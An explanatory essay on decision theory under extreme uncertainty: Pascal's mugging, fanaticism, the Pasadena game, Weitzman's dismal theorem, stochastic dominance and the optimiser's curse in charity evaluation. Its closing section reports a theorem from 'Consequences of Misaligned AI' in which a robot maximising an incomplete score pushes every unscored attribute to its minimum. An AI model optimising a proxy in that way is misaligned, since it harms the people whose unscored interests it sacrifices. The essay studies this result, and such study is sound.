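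A forum post called *Summary* outlines a working paper in which the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that discounting small probabilities doesn't defeat the case for longtermism. This is plausible if the threshold for discounting applies to what a large group can do together, but much less plausible if each person applies it to her own donation.

Ignoring tiny probabilities also permits reckless behaviour. If the threshold is one in a million, a company could accept a dollar for taking a one in 10 million chance of destroying a city, because it would treat the city as safe. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek credits this kind of objection to Yoaav Isaacs. Nick Smith defends the weaker view that a person may ignore tiny probabilities but doesn't have to, which would still allow the company to take the dollar.

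A threshold also handles the devil's offers poorly. Suppose the dying person ignores anything less likely than 1 in 1,000, a threshold already far higher than most people would accept for a risk of death. She takes 6,904 swaps and refuses the next one because it would push her chance of survival just below the threshold. By then she already has a 99.9 per cent chance of dying that night.

### Accepting fanaticism

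Some philosophers conclude that the calculation is right. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines fanaticism as the view that, however good an outcome is, a minute probability of something vastly better can be better than it. The definition treats bad outcomes the same way. Hayden Wilkinson has defended the view. Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness and set out its drawbacks alongside those of its rivals.

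Their argument starts with a good outcome that is certain. If a large enough gain always justifies a small enough increase in risk, we can replace the outcome with one that is slightly less likely and much better. We can repeat this until the probability is as small as we like. Each prospect is better than the one before, so the last should be better than the first, which is fanaticism. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up one of two principles:

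- that a large enough gain always justifies a small enough increase in risk;
- that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

People who accept fanaticism have to give up other plausible principles. Beckstead and Thomas show that gambles with no upper limit on the prize bring fanaticism into conflict with dominance rules, which concern options at least as good as their rivals however things turn out. Fanatics also have to rank any chance of an infinite reward above any certain finite one, which brings back Pascal's wager.

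Even people who doubt fanaticism find it hard to avoid. Suppose a person gives a probability of 1 per cent to the theory that value has no limit, and 99 per cent to a theory on which nothing is worth more than 100. If she weighs the two theories by their probabilities and measures value on a common scale, a prize of 10²⁰ counts for 10¹⁸ because of the theory she thinks is almost certainly wrong. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who handles moral uncertainty with expected utility in this way must become reckless if she gives recklessness any credence. This is a reason to be suspicious of both fanaticism and that way of handling moral uncertainty.

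Defenders can say that our reaction to the mugging is a poor guide, because nobody has a feel for the difference between 10²⁰ and 10³⁰. That weakens the intuition against paying, but it doesn't solve a practical problem that another commenter raised under Yudkowsky's 2007 post. If a fanatic always gives in to a big enough number, anyone can control the fanatic's choices by making one up.

In practice, a fanatic might not pay either. Five dollars given to the stranger can't also go to research, which might have a better chance of an equally large benefit. If research had a 10⁻¹² chance of producing a value of 10²⁰, and the stranger had a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of producing the same value, giving to research would have 10,000 times the expected value. Fanaticism implies that some long shot beats the safe option, but it doesn't imply that the stranger's offer is the best long shot. This makes the view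 less absurd, but the fanatic still has to give up every modest, certain good for whichever long shot has the highest expected value.

### Telling a mugging from a good long shot

Small-probability discounting and fanaticism both make probability and value the only things that matter. Kaczmarek thinks this is why neither gives the right answer in a pair of cases. In *Mugger*, a shifty man promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension in exchange for pocket change. In *Moonshot*, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. In exchange for pocket change, the warlord promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn seven days from now. Even if the two offers have the same expected value, most people would refuse the man's offer and accept the warlord's.

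Kaczmarek's explanation is that snow in Los Angeles is unlikely but fits our understanding of the world, whereas a working magic spell would force us to abandon that understanding. Ten heads in a row is also unlikely, but it wouldn't force anyone to revise a theory of coins. At first, he suggests that we may ignore an outcome if it would require a large enough change to our understanding of the world.

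Kaczmarek then finds a problem with the rule. Suppose someone is split evenly between two theories of physics, and a device in his garage would destroy the world if one were true and do nothing if the other were. He obviously shouldn't switch it on, even though the disaster might seem far-fetched enough to ignore when averaged over the two theories. Kaczmarek therefore revises the rule so that we may ignore an outcome if the theories on which it is possible have a tiny combined probability.

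The revised rule separates the two cases, but it brings back the need for a threshold, this time for how improbable the theories must be instead of the outcomes. The rule also only permits refusing the man, so a person who wants to pay him may do so. Martin Smith has proposed a similar test based on how far-fetched an outcome is, though Kaczmarek thinks Smith's version would allow people to refuse the warlord too.

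Even a perfect test for magic would not stop every mugging, because a mugger can appeal to plausible facts instead. In Balfour's (2021) *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks Pascal to buy him a pint in a pub, citing humanity's long future and the minute probability that an everyday act will affect it. Hiller and Hasan note that if those considerations count in full, a person should devote even her smallest decisions to the distant future. They don't accept Balfour's conclusion, because they think at least some of the effects he describes are symmetrical. Their reply depends on the earlier disagreement over unknown effects. The pub case is harmless if it is like Greaves's old lady, but not if we have reasons on both sides that we can't weigh.

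Many ordinary safety measures aren't Pascal's muggings, although people also describe them that way. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives the example of pilots who train for emergencies that they will probably never face. A pilot who skipped a briefing would usually still land safely. Buildings are similar, with perhaps one disaster per million structure-years. The rate is low because designers, builders and inspectors all take precautions, each of which prevents very few disasters. If a check prevents one crash per 10 million flights, and there are 30 million flights a year, it prevents three crashes a year, which is a measurable benefit even though no individual pilot is likely to see it.

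Yudkowsky, who coined the name "Pascal's mugging", similarly complains that people use it for any charitable appeal with high stakes, even when the probability isn't small. He also thinks Bostrom's numbers are too low to cause the original problem, because he is willing to give a stranger's claim to magic powers a probability below 10⁻¹⁸. He thinks the promised payoff must be something like a googolplex to outweigh the probability penalty for complexity.

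### Dropping improbable terms as a standing rule

The same reasoning applies to an analyst who routinely deletes unlikely outcomes. Suppose the safety officer at the chemical plant has listed 1,000 ways for a tank to explode, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year. An explosion would cost $50 million. If she deletes every line with a probability below 1 in 10,000, she removes all 1,000, which together have a probability of about 1 per cent per year and an expected cost of about $500,000 a year. A safeguard that prevents all of them for $200,000 a year is worth buying, but her report would show no benefit from it.

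She can avoid this by adding up the probabilities of outcomes that have the same consequence, across all the times the plant will face the risk, before deciding what to leave out. She also has to consider how bad the outcome is. If the explosion could destroy a city, even a combined probability of 1 in 10 million might matter.

The break-even probability is more useful than a fixed threshold for this. If a safeguard costs 5 and prevents a loss of 5 million, it is worth having if it lowers the probability of the loss by more than one in a million. Test results and accident records can help the officer judge whether it does. For the stranger in the alley, the break-even probability was 5 × 10⁻²⁰, and no record could help her judge whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁹ or 10⁻²¹. She can reasonably leave his claim out of the total because she has no way to evaluate it, but she can't leave out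 the exploding tank just because it is also improbable.

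## Unknown terms whose average does not exist

Someone who keeps R uncertain can add the average of R to M and still choose by expected value. But some distributions have no average, and if R follows one of them, D has no expected value either. This can happen even when R is symmetric about zero.

### A symmetric curve with no mean

The standard example is the Cauchy distribution. It looks much like a bell curve, with one peak at zero and the same shape on both sides. Its density is

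p(x) = 1 / (π(1 + x²)).

The difference is in the tails. The probability of a value beyond 100 in either direction is about 0.64 per cent, and beyond 1,000 it is about 0.064 per cent. Values ten times as large are only ten times as rare, whereas under a normal distribution they would practically never occur. Because its tails are this heavy, the distribution has no mean.

To see why, multiply each value by its density and add up the results from zero to some limit T. The total is

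ln(1 + T²) / 2π,

which is 2.2 when T is a thousand, 4.4 when T is a million and 8.8 when T is a trillion. It never stops growing. The negative half grows just as fast in the other direction, so the mean would have to be infinity minus infinity, which has no definite value.

The total depends on where one stops adding. The halves cancel if one adds from −T to T, but the total from −T to 2T approaches 0.22 as T grows. If the curve is stretched so that R has an even chance of lying between −100 and 100, stopping at −T and 2T makes the average of R about 22, while stopping at −2T and T makes it about −22. With M = 10, A comes out ahead by 32 in the first case and behind by 12 in the second.

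Simulation doesn't help, because the average of a million independent draws from a Cauchy distribution is as spread out as a single draw. But the probability that A is better is still well defined. It is 53 per cent, almost the same as when R followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100.

Evidential symmetry does not guarantee that R averages zero. Greaves's two stories about the dictator cancel each other, but with infinitely many such pairs, about worse and worse dictators, the total may depend on the order in which they are added.

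### The Pasadena game

*Vexing expectations* (Nover and Hájek, 2004) describes a coin game with this problem. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, she wins 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
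| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |

Adding the last column in this order gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which is about 0.69. But the coin doesn't determine the order of the rows, and adding them in a different order can give a different total.

| Order of addition, repeated forever | Total |
|---|---|
| One gain, then one loss | 0.69 |
| Two gains, then one loss | 1.04 |
| One gain, then four losses | 0 |
| One gain, then sixteen losses | −0.69 |

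Each order uses every row exactly once. Because the gains alone add up to infinity and so do the losses, a suitable order can produce any total. Nover and Hájek point out that one can apparently make the game as attractive or unattractive as one likes by rearranging its payoff table.

The problem spreads to any option that might lead to the game. If an option has a probability q of doing so, every entry in the last column is multiplied by q, but the entries can still be rearranged to give any total. This is as true for q = 10⁻²⁰ as for q = 1/2. Pascal's mugging had a break-even probability below which the stranger's offer didn't matter, but the Pasadena game has no such threshold. *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Wilkinson 2026) gives the example of someone choosing between Sugar Puffs and Frosties for breakfast. If both choices carry the same tiny chance of such a game, it doesn't even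 follow from expected value theory that they are equally good.

One could give the game a probability of exactly zero. Wilkinson thinks that may be reasonable, because a person may know that nobody will ever play it. That person can also treat every outcome as possible without taking every conceivable distribution over outcomes seriously.

He puts more weight on a model of the distant future in which life spreads through space in clusters. These eventually lie too far apart for a disaster in one to reach the others, and each cluster may found new ones before it dies out. If each founds 0.9 others on average, the expected total starting from one cluster is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 clusters. If each founds one other on average, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which grows without limit, even though the line is certain to die out eventually. The lives in those clusters might be good or bad on average,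 so the total value has an infinite expected gain and an infinite expected loss.

The model works only if each cluster is at least as likely to reproduce as to die and the total has no ceiling. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, notes that the speed of light and the heat death of the universe seem to set fairly hard limits on how far and how long civilisations can spread, unless speculative physics turns out to be right. Wilkinson replies that any probability above zero for his model is enough for the average not to exist. That is mathematically correct, but it means that a possibility most physicists might dismiss can stop anyone from comparing charities. With a known ceiling, the average would exist, but it might depend mostly on where the ceiling was.

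### The dismal theorem

Economists met a similar problem in work on climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that if people don't know how widely outcomes vary, the resulting distribution has heavy tails even after they have learned from the data. His result is known as the dismal theorem. A simplified version of the argument has four steps:

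1. Let C be future consumption as a share of today's, and suppose that ln C follows a bell curve centred on zero with a known standard deviation σ.
2. Suppose that an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/C², a common kind of assumption in economics. Halving consumption then makes an extra unit four times as valuable. The expected value of an extra unit is e^(2σ²), which is 1.08 when σ is 0.2.
3. In fact, people have to estimate σ from n past observations. Averaging over all the values of σ that could have produced those observations replaces the bell curve with one whose tails shrink only as a power of the distance from the centre.
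4. As ln C falls, the value of an extra unit rises exponentially. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the most extreme losses contribute more and more to the total, and the expected value is infinite.

More observations raise the power in the third step, but no finite number of them changes the conclusion. Taken literally, that conclusion implies that people today should give up almost everything to secure a little more consumption for the future.

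Weitzman keeps the expected value finite by putting a floor under consumption, but the value grows without limit as the floor approaches zero. The table shows this for the simplified version, assuming that the observations also suggest a spread of 0.2 and that people start with no view about the scale.

| Lowest possible consumption, as a share of today's | Spread known | Spread estimated from 10 observations | Spread estimated from 3 observations |
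|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 1.08 | 1.11 | 2.7 |
| One millionth | 1.08 | 1.12 | 3.8 million |
| One billionth | 1.08 | 115 | 1.1 trillion |

The argument for bounding the loss is that the enormous figures come from worlds in which people consume a millionth or a billionth of what they do now, which nobody could survive. Extinction may be the worst outcome, and if the loss from it is finite, however large, the expected loss is finite too.

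The formula for the value of consumption is just as important. Suppose an extra unit is worth e^(2 − 2C) instead of 1/C². Both formulas give 1 at today's level, and they nearly agree about small changes from it. But the new one never exceeds e², about 7.4, even when consumption falls to zero, so the expected value can't exceed that either, however heavy the tails are. People's ordinary choices provide little evidence about which formula is right near zero, because hardly any of them involve losing nearly everything.

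Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of distributions, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and doesn't apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the technicalities. The objections don't refute a modest version of those ideas, which is that an assumption about the worst case can matter far more than anything known about the likely ones. With only three observations, for example, lowering the floor on consumption from a hundredth to a millionth of today's level multiplies the answer by more than a million.

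### Comparing options state by state

When neither option has an expected value, the difference between them may still have one. In 2008, the philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed relative expectation theory, which subtracts the options' values in each state of the world before averaging:

RE(A, B) = p₁(a₁ − b₁) + p₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

A is better if this sum is positive. For example, the Altadena game is the Pasadena game with every payoff raised by one dollar. If both use the same coin tosses, Altadena pays a dollar more in every state, so the relative expectation is 1. The standard axioms of decision theory don't guarantee that Altadena is better. Hajek and Nover, in *Complex Expectations*, report a proof by Terrence Fine that those axioms are consistent with any finite values for the two games, including a higher value for Pasadena.

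An unknown term cancels out in Colyvan's calculation when it has the same value under both options in every state, as the butter did in the omelet table. If A yields 10 + X and B yields X, the difference is 10 whether or not X has a mean.

The unknown term doesn't cancel if the options only share its probability distribution. Suppose A yields 10 + X and B yields Y, where X and Y are independent draws from the same Cauchy distribution. The difference is 10 + X − Y, and X − Y follows a Cauchy distribution twice as wide, so the relative expectation doesn't exist. The conservationist would have this problem if releasing the moth and uprooting cactus led to different strangers meeting, with equally unpredictable results.

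Later versions of the theory therefore match outcomes by rank instead of by state. They compare A's median outcome with B's, A's 90th-percentile outcome with B's, and so on. A is then ahead of B by 10 at every rank, and X and Y no longer affect the comparison.

This works only if the two distributions of unknown effects have the same shape and width. If the unknown effects of the moth are spread 1 per cent more widely than those of uprooting, the gaps between matched outcomes follow a Cauchy distribution (shifted by 10) and have no average. Wilkinson points out that the theory also fails when an option changes the probability of facing such a distribution. It can't determine whether a project that makes human extinction less likely is worth doing if his model describes what happens when humanity survives.

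Wilkinson suggests an extension that cuts off equal shares of probability at the top and bottom of the distributions, averages the gaps that remain, and then lets the discarded shares shrink towards zero. Under this rule, symmetric unknown effects average to zero, and the moth's lead is 10 again. But the zero follows from the decision to cut both ends equally. He defends the equal cut on the grounds that it is the only one that always values a symmetric prospect at its midpoint. This defence assumes the principle that defenders of cancelling wanted to establish.

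His rule makes the options comparable again, but it has other problems. Mixing two options with the same third option can change which of them is better. The rule also brings back a form of fanaticism, because if the future is more likely to be good than bad under his model, any increase in humanity's chance of reaching it, however small, outweighs any finite benefit to people alive now.

### Choosing without an average

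Stochastic dominance compares options without using averages. Option A stochastically dominates option B if A is at least as likely as B to produce an outcome at least as good as x for every level x, and more likely for some x. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The $2 ticket dominates, although it pays nothing when the coin lands heads. Altadena dominates Pasadena for the same reason, even if the two games use separate coin tosses.

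Hardly any decision theorists think it is rational to choose a dominated option. Tarsney makes the much bolder proposal that rationality requires only avoiding dominated options. This seems far too permissive. It would allow someone to choose a 0.51 probability of saving 10 lives over a 0.5 probability of saving 1,000, because the smaller rescue is slightly more likely to save somebody.

Tarsney answers that someone who cares about the total value in the world is also uncertain about the part her choice can't affect, and that this uncertainty can make one option dominate another when it otherwise wouldn't.

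Take his example of a gamble that saves two lives with a probability of one half and otherwise causes one death. The alternative is to do nothing. Neither option dominates by itself, since doing nothing is certain to avoid a loss and the gamble may bring a gain. Now let b be the total value of everything else, measured in lives, and pick any level x. The gamble can affect whether the total reaches x in two ways:

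- If b is less than 2 below x, winning lifts the total to x or above.
- If b is at x or less than 1 above it, losing drops the total below x.

Winning and losing are equally likely, so the gamble raises the chance of reaching x whenever b is more likely to fall in the 2-unit interval below x than in the 1-unit interval above it. If the density of b never changes by more than a factor of two over a distance of 3, this holds for every x, and the gamble dominates.

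In one example, Tarsney uses a background with exponential tails and a 95 per cent chance of lying between −500 and 500 lives. He keeps the one-half chance of causing a death, gives the rescue a probability p, and assumes that nothing happens otherwise. The last row of the table below extends his calculation to a much larger prize.

| Lives saved if the rescue works | Higher expected value if p is above | Dominates doing nothing if p is above |
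|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.252 |
| 2,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0030 |
| 10²⁰ | 5 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.0030 |

For the ordinary rescue, dominance is almost as demanding as expected value. For a huge prize it requires much less, because the chance of winning can't raise the chance of reaching any particular level by more than p, however many lives are at stake. The one-half chance of a death lowers the chance of reaching that level by an amount that doesn't depend on the prize. If p is too small to make up for this, the person may either refuse or accept the gamble, since neither option dominates the other.

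The method works even if the background has no mean. In another of Tarsney's examples, Methuselah, the only sentient being in the universe, can take 100 happy years for certain or a 0.1 chance of 1,500. A box will then add a number of happy or unhappy years drawn from a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 10,000, so neither choice has an expected value. But the gamble gives him a 50.16 per cent chance of at least 100 happy years in total, compared with 50 per cent for the safe option, and a better chance of reaching any other total too. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) studied the same effect independently in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* and found that, with suitable background risk, comparing averages is a good guide to dominance.

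### What the background has to be like

Tarsney's result assumes that the value of the choice and the value of the background add together, and that the background value is independent of both what the person chooses and how the choice turns out. The background value's distribution must also be wide compared with the stakes, with tails at least as heavy as exponential ones.

He expects such tails mainly because of the size of the universe. Astronomers know of no upper limit to it, and one prior they have proposed for its volume, V, has a density that falls only as V^(−5/3). If the number of beings whose lives matter grows with the volume, uncertainty about total value has a heavy tail too. He adds that giving any positive probability to a heavy-tailed theory gives the overall distribution a heavy tail. A small chance of a Pasadena game similarly makes expected values undefined, but the heavy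 tail here makes options easier to rank.

The condition on the tails makes dominance fragile. Suppose the background in the two-lives gamble follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 250, which also puts about 95 per cent of its probability between −500 and 500. The gamble still improves the odds at every total anyone could care about, but not at totals below about −30,000, which are 120 standard deviations from the mean. It therefore no longer dominates, and Tarsney's rule permits doing nothing. It seems wrong for the choice to depend on outcomes with a probability of roughly one in 10³⁰⁰⁰. A person could require dominance only at totals she has a real chance of reaching, but she would then need a probability threshold again.

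The rule also sets no fixed threshold against Pascal's mugging. In a choice between saving one life for certain and a tiny chance of saving an astronomical number, dominance can't require the long shot if its probability is below roughly one divided by the width of the background. Tarsney considers a width of a billion lives conservative, which gives a threshold of about one in a billion. If the right width is 10³⁰ lives, dominance could require someone to act on a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Tarsney would accept that as a discovery, because he trusts the argument for dominance more than intuitions about long shots.

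Many people will find it odd that uncertainty about distant galaxies should affect whether to attempt a rescue here. Tarsney replies with Methuselah's box. The box clearly gives Methuselah a reason to take the long shot, and for someone who counts all welfare equally, it doesn't matter whether the uncertain years belong to her or to strangers in another galaxy. This reply is convincing for a strict utilitarian but weaker for a doctor who cares about how many of her own patients survive, since her background uncertainty may span only a few hundred lives. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to replace expected value with dominance entirely, and prefers to keep dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail.

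The independence assumption limits how much dominance can help with most of the unknown terms in a real calculation. The conservationist can treat life in other galaxies as background, but not the chance that the moth becomes a pest, because that depends on whether she releases it. She would have to count this as a possible result of the release and give it a probability, and Tarsney assumes throughout that people can assign precise probabilities. Uncertainty about how much a life is worth is also a problem, because it affects both the lives at stake and the lives in the background.

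## Choosing the highest score when the score is incomplete

A funder may score thirty charities and give to the one with the highest score. Even if R averages zero for a charity picked at random, it may not average zero for the charity with the highest score, because choosing by score also selects for anything that tends to accompany a high score.

It helps to measure each option against the average of the list, so that the average M and the average R are both zero. Suppose that each extra point of M comes with b fewer points of R, on average. An option with a score of M is then worth

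M − bM = (1 − b)M

on average. If b is zero, the winner is worth what its score suggests. If b is 0.2, a winner that scores 50 is worth 40, which is disappointing but still more than any other option on the list can be expected to offer. If b is above one, the option with the highest score is the worst choice.

### Missing terms unrelated to the score

The funder's gift will change which strangers meet, whichever charity she supports, as helping the old lady across the road does in Greaves's example. Nobody has a reason to expect these effects to be better or worse for charities with high scores. So b is zero, and choosing from thirty charities adds no bias.

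Leaving such terms out still leads to worse choices on average. Suppose there are ten options, and M and R are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score averages 1.54, and the option with that score is also worth 1.54 on average. Someone who could also see R would pick the highest total, which averages 1.54 × √2, or 2.18. The funder's choice is worth 0.64 less on average because she doesn't know R, but her forecast of its value is right on average.

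This depends on R being unrelated to the score. Suppose the conservationist had thirty insects to choose from and scored each by how much cactus it ate in a trial. The insect that ate the most might also be the most likely to move on to native plants, in which case b would be positive.

### The optimiser's curse

Errors in the score also make b positive. If an analyst sets an option's M 5 too high, its R includes a correction of −5. Overestimated options are more likely to rank first, so the winner's R tends to be negative even when the errors average zero across all the options.

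*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the problem its name. In the paper's simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who believes it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment rises to 1.54 with ten options and about 2 with thirty.

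The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. In the table, the three true values are equally spaced, and all distances are in standard deviations of the error.

| Gap between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper gave 0.22 for a gap of 1. In their correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced this to a mistake in their simulation and published the higher figures.

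*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, stresses that the curse makes the forecast too optimistic but doesn't necessarily make the choice bad. In 2007 he and two colleagues had studied the same bias in a long series of choices between two options. Suppose a department makes 100 such choices, the two options are always equally good, and the errors again have a standard deviation of 1. On average, each winner looks 0.56 better than it is, so the department overestimates the programme's total value by about 56. The department could not have chosen better, but its budget is wrong, and the expected error grows with the number of choices.

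### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior guess before ranking the options:

adjusted estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior guess,

where

α = 1 / (1 + (spread of the errors / spread of the true values)²).

If the options share the same prior and the same α, this α is 1 − b.

*The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, gives an example in which charities' true effects have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. For well-studied charities, the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 50, so α is 0.8 and an estimate of 250 lives falls to 200. For speculative charities, the errors have a standard deviation of 200, so α is 0.2 and an estimate of 900 lives falls to 180, below the well-studied charity's 200.

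The correction changes the ranking because some charities' estimates are more reliable than others. If every charity had an α of 0.8, all the estimates would shrink but stay in the same order. titotal simulated a list of 15 speculative and 15 well-studied charities, with the two kinds equally good on average. A speculative charity had the highest raw estimate 93 per cent of the time, but giving to the well-studied charity with the highest raw estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as giving to the charity with the highest raw estimate overall. After the correction, a well-studied charity ranked first about 90 per cent of the time, and the top-ranked charity was of the right kind in about 75 per cent of cases, up from about 30 per cent.

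The correction works because it gives the funder the true value she should expect, given the estimate she has. An unbiased estimate doesn't give her this, because it is right on average for a given true value. If the prior and the spreads are right, picking the highest adjusted estimate adds no further bias. A commenter under Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* disagreed, objecting that the adjustment only produces a new batch of estimates with the same problem. If the prior or the spreads are wrong, the adjustment may only hide old mistakes, as another commenter pointed out.

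Sometimes the data are enough to estimate the spread of the true values. In a third commenter's example, there are ten boxes of gold coins. The first is labelled 50 and holds exactly 50. The labels on the other nine include noise equal to the difference between the rolls of two 20-sided dice, and the highest is 60. The variance of the nine labels is about 71.5, and the dice alone would produce 66.5, which leaves only about 5 for real differences between the boxes, so α is about 0.07. The nine labels average 48.6, so the best estimate for the box labelled 60 is about 49. The first box is therefore the better choice, and the other nine in fact held 45 coins each.

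### Karnofsky's use of the correction

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar argument in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), without mentioning the optimiser's curse. He asks whether a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars should rank above one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. He points to a beer-rating site that starts every beer with ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. That method would give the first restaurant a score of (15 + 36.6)/13, or 3.97, and the second 4.70.

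He admits that choosing ten imaginary reviews over one or a hundred is a judgement call, and that it's even less clear what average to use for a charity. It could be the average for other deworming charities, all health charities, or everything an altruist might pay for. He also applies the method to Pascal's mugging, where a larger promise ends up worth less, as it did with the narrow prior in tobycrisford's essay. If the prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and a claim of X has an error as large as X, the adjusted value is X / (X² + 1).

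Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, extends the method to models with missing parameters. He considers how each model's estimate would change if someone filled in those parameters. He expects no change on average, but a crude model's estimate could change a lot. He then weights each model by the inverse of the variance of that possible change.

For example, suppose a bet on a fair coin and an investment in a little-known business both have a calculated expected gain of $50, while a person's record with similar bets suggests an average of −$10, with a standard deviation of $20. If the error in the coin calculation has a standard deviation of $1, combining it with the record gives an estimate of almost $50. If the error in the business calculation has a standard deviation of $100, the combined estimate is about −$8. This is a sensible way to account for missing parameters,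 but it assumes that they are as likely to raise the answer as to lower it. If the model's builder has mostly left out costs, the calculated gain should be reduced as well as given less weight.

A funder rarely sees the true effects, so she has to guess both spreads. The curse is worse than the formula implies if the errors have heavier tails than a bell curve, and milder if the options share some of their errors. titotal reports that GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse because of such difficulties, and that it believes its close scrutiny of charities already reduces the problem. GiveWell does multiply the estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13, because most of the evidence comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. titotal doubts that scrutiny is enough if one charity's estimate remains much more uncertain than another's.

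A donor who relies on intuition faces the same problem, because comparing how she feels about several groups is also choosing the best of several uncertain options (Coverage Critic, 2019). The correction should be most reliable where people measure similar things repeatedly. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) tests a version of it in simulations and on real data at Meta, and reports that it reduced bias more than existing methods did, even when the data departed substantially from its assumptions. This result is more encouraging for a company with many results to learn from than for a funder with one trial of deworming.

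### Dropping a noisy term or shrinking it

*Estimates vs. Head to head comparisons* (Christiano, 2013), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that estimating each option separately and picking the higher estimate isn't always the best way to choose. Commenters on the post disagreed about whether to leave out very noisy terms. One said that including a term whose average is close to zero and whose variance is large usually does more harm than good. Another replied that one should shrink the term towards its prior and keep it.

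Suppose the conservationist knows that an insect's effect on other wildlife has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. A survey can measure each insect's effect, with some error. The middle three columns show how far off she would typically be about this effect.

| Standard deviation of the survey's error | Use the survey as it is | Drop the term | Shrink it | Weight on the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
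| 3 | 3 | 10 | 2.9 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 7.1 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 30 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.1 |
| 300 | 300 | 10 | 9.99 | 0.001 |

Both commenters are partly right. Dropping the term beats using the raw survey whenever the survey's error is larger than the real variation between insects. Shrinking beats both, but by the last row the gain is so small that she would do better to spend her time on something else, as the advocate of shrinking also accepted.

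She doesn't need an exact weight either. Any weight above zero and below twice the ideal one gives a smaller error than dropping the term. In the third row, that means any weight above zero and below 0.2. Using the raw survey is the worst policy in that row, and it is especially harmful when she ranks thirty insects, because the survey's errors would then largely determine which one ranked first.

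Dropping the term sets it to zero, which is harmless here only because zero is also the prior average. If insects released elsewhere had done 20 points of damage on average, she should enter −20 when she drops the survey.

### When the missing term competes with the score

Shrinking doesn't help when getting more of what the score counts means having less of what it leaves out. Suppose a charity divides 10 units of money between two programmes. Spending x on the first and y on the second produces a value of √x + √y, but the funder's score counts only √x.

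| x | y | Score (√x) | Missing term (√y) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 0 | 3.16 |

An even split is best, with a total of 4.47. Maximising the score puts everything into the first programme and gives 3.16. Choosing x at random between 0 and 10 would do better, with an average total of 4.22.

If the charity starts with x = 1, raising the score still raises the total until x reaches 5, and the total doesn't drop below its starting value until x passes 9. Near any point on this path, the missing term falls by √x/√y points per extra point of score. That is a third of a point at x = 1, one point at x = 5 and three points at x = 9. This rate corresponds to b, and the total begins to fall when the rate passes one.

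Competition is harmful here because each programme has diminishing returns. If the value were x + y, every split would be worth 10 and the funder could safely ignore the second programme.

A funder who chooses from a fixed list may never see the extremes, because few charities will have put everything into one programme. But charities can respond to the score. Karnofsky warned in 2011 that donors who rely on explicit estimates reward charities for announcing whichever programme scores highest. If charities also move their money into that programme, they will push x towards 10 themselves.

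### A theorem about omitted features

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result of this kind. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a score that depends on only some of them. They assume that:

- more of any attribute is better for the person, and more of any scored attribute raises the score;
- all the attributes draw on a common limit, so at the limit, having more of one means having less of another;
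- each attribute has a minimum;
- the robot keeps raising the score as far as the limit allows.

Under these assumptions, if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every unscored attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could get a higher score by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to raise a scored attribute.

A second theorem gives the condition under which maximising every incomplete score can lead to a loss of any size. This happens if and only if, for every level of value u, the possible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, that means changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. A loss of any size here means that, for every u, maximising the score eventually brings the value down to u or below, provided that some unscored attribute has a low enough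 minimum. Given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns on every attribute are enough to satisfy the condition.

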